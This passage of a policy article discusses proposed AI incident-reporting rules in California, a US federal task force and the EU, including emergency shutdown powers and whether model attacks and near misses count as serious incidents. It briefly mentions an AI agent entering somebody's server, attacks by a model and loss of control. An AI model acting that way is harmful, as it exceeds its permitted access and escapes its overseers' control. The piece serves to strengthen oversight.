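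The recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. A shorter deadline makes the choice of trigger more important. A developer can usually find out in two days whether its agent entered somebody's server, but probably not whether the event shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

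None of this is law yet. Legislators returned to Sacramento on 7 December and could propose new bills from that day. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting" into law. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and plans to introduce AI safety legislation there.

Hoefer reports that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for doing so. The demand is broad enough to cover harmless events, but it comes from a task force and is not a statute with a penalty. According to CounselStack's text of SB 53, Cal OES could designate a resulting federal standard only if the standard was intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

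In the EU, the Commission could clarify a good deal without new legislation. Its July 2025 guidelines already describe serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents because of what they may mean for a developer's other duties. This passage, which Herbosch notes, strengthens the case for reporting a break-in that led to none of the Act's four harms. The guidelines do not bind courts, but only the Commission enforces these rules.

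Herbosch wants amended guidelines to confirm that attacks by a model count as serious incidents, and to settle whether near misses count too. The reporting duty would then also cover other systemic risks that materialise or materially increase, including loss of control. For a model that a developer never releases, Herbosch suggests requiring a report if the model has a substantial effect within the EU, but doubts whether the present Act allows this. That change would probably need an amendment from the EU's legislators, because guidelines can interpret "serious incident" but can't extend the Act to models it excludes.
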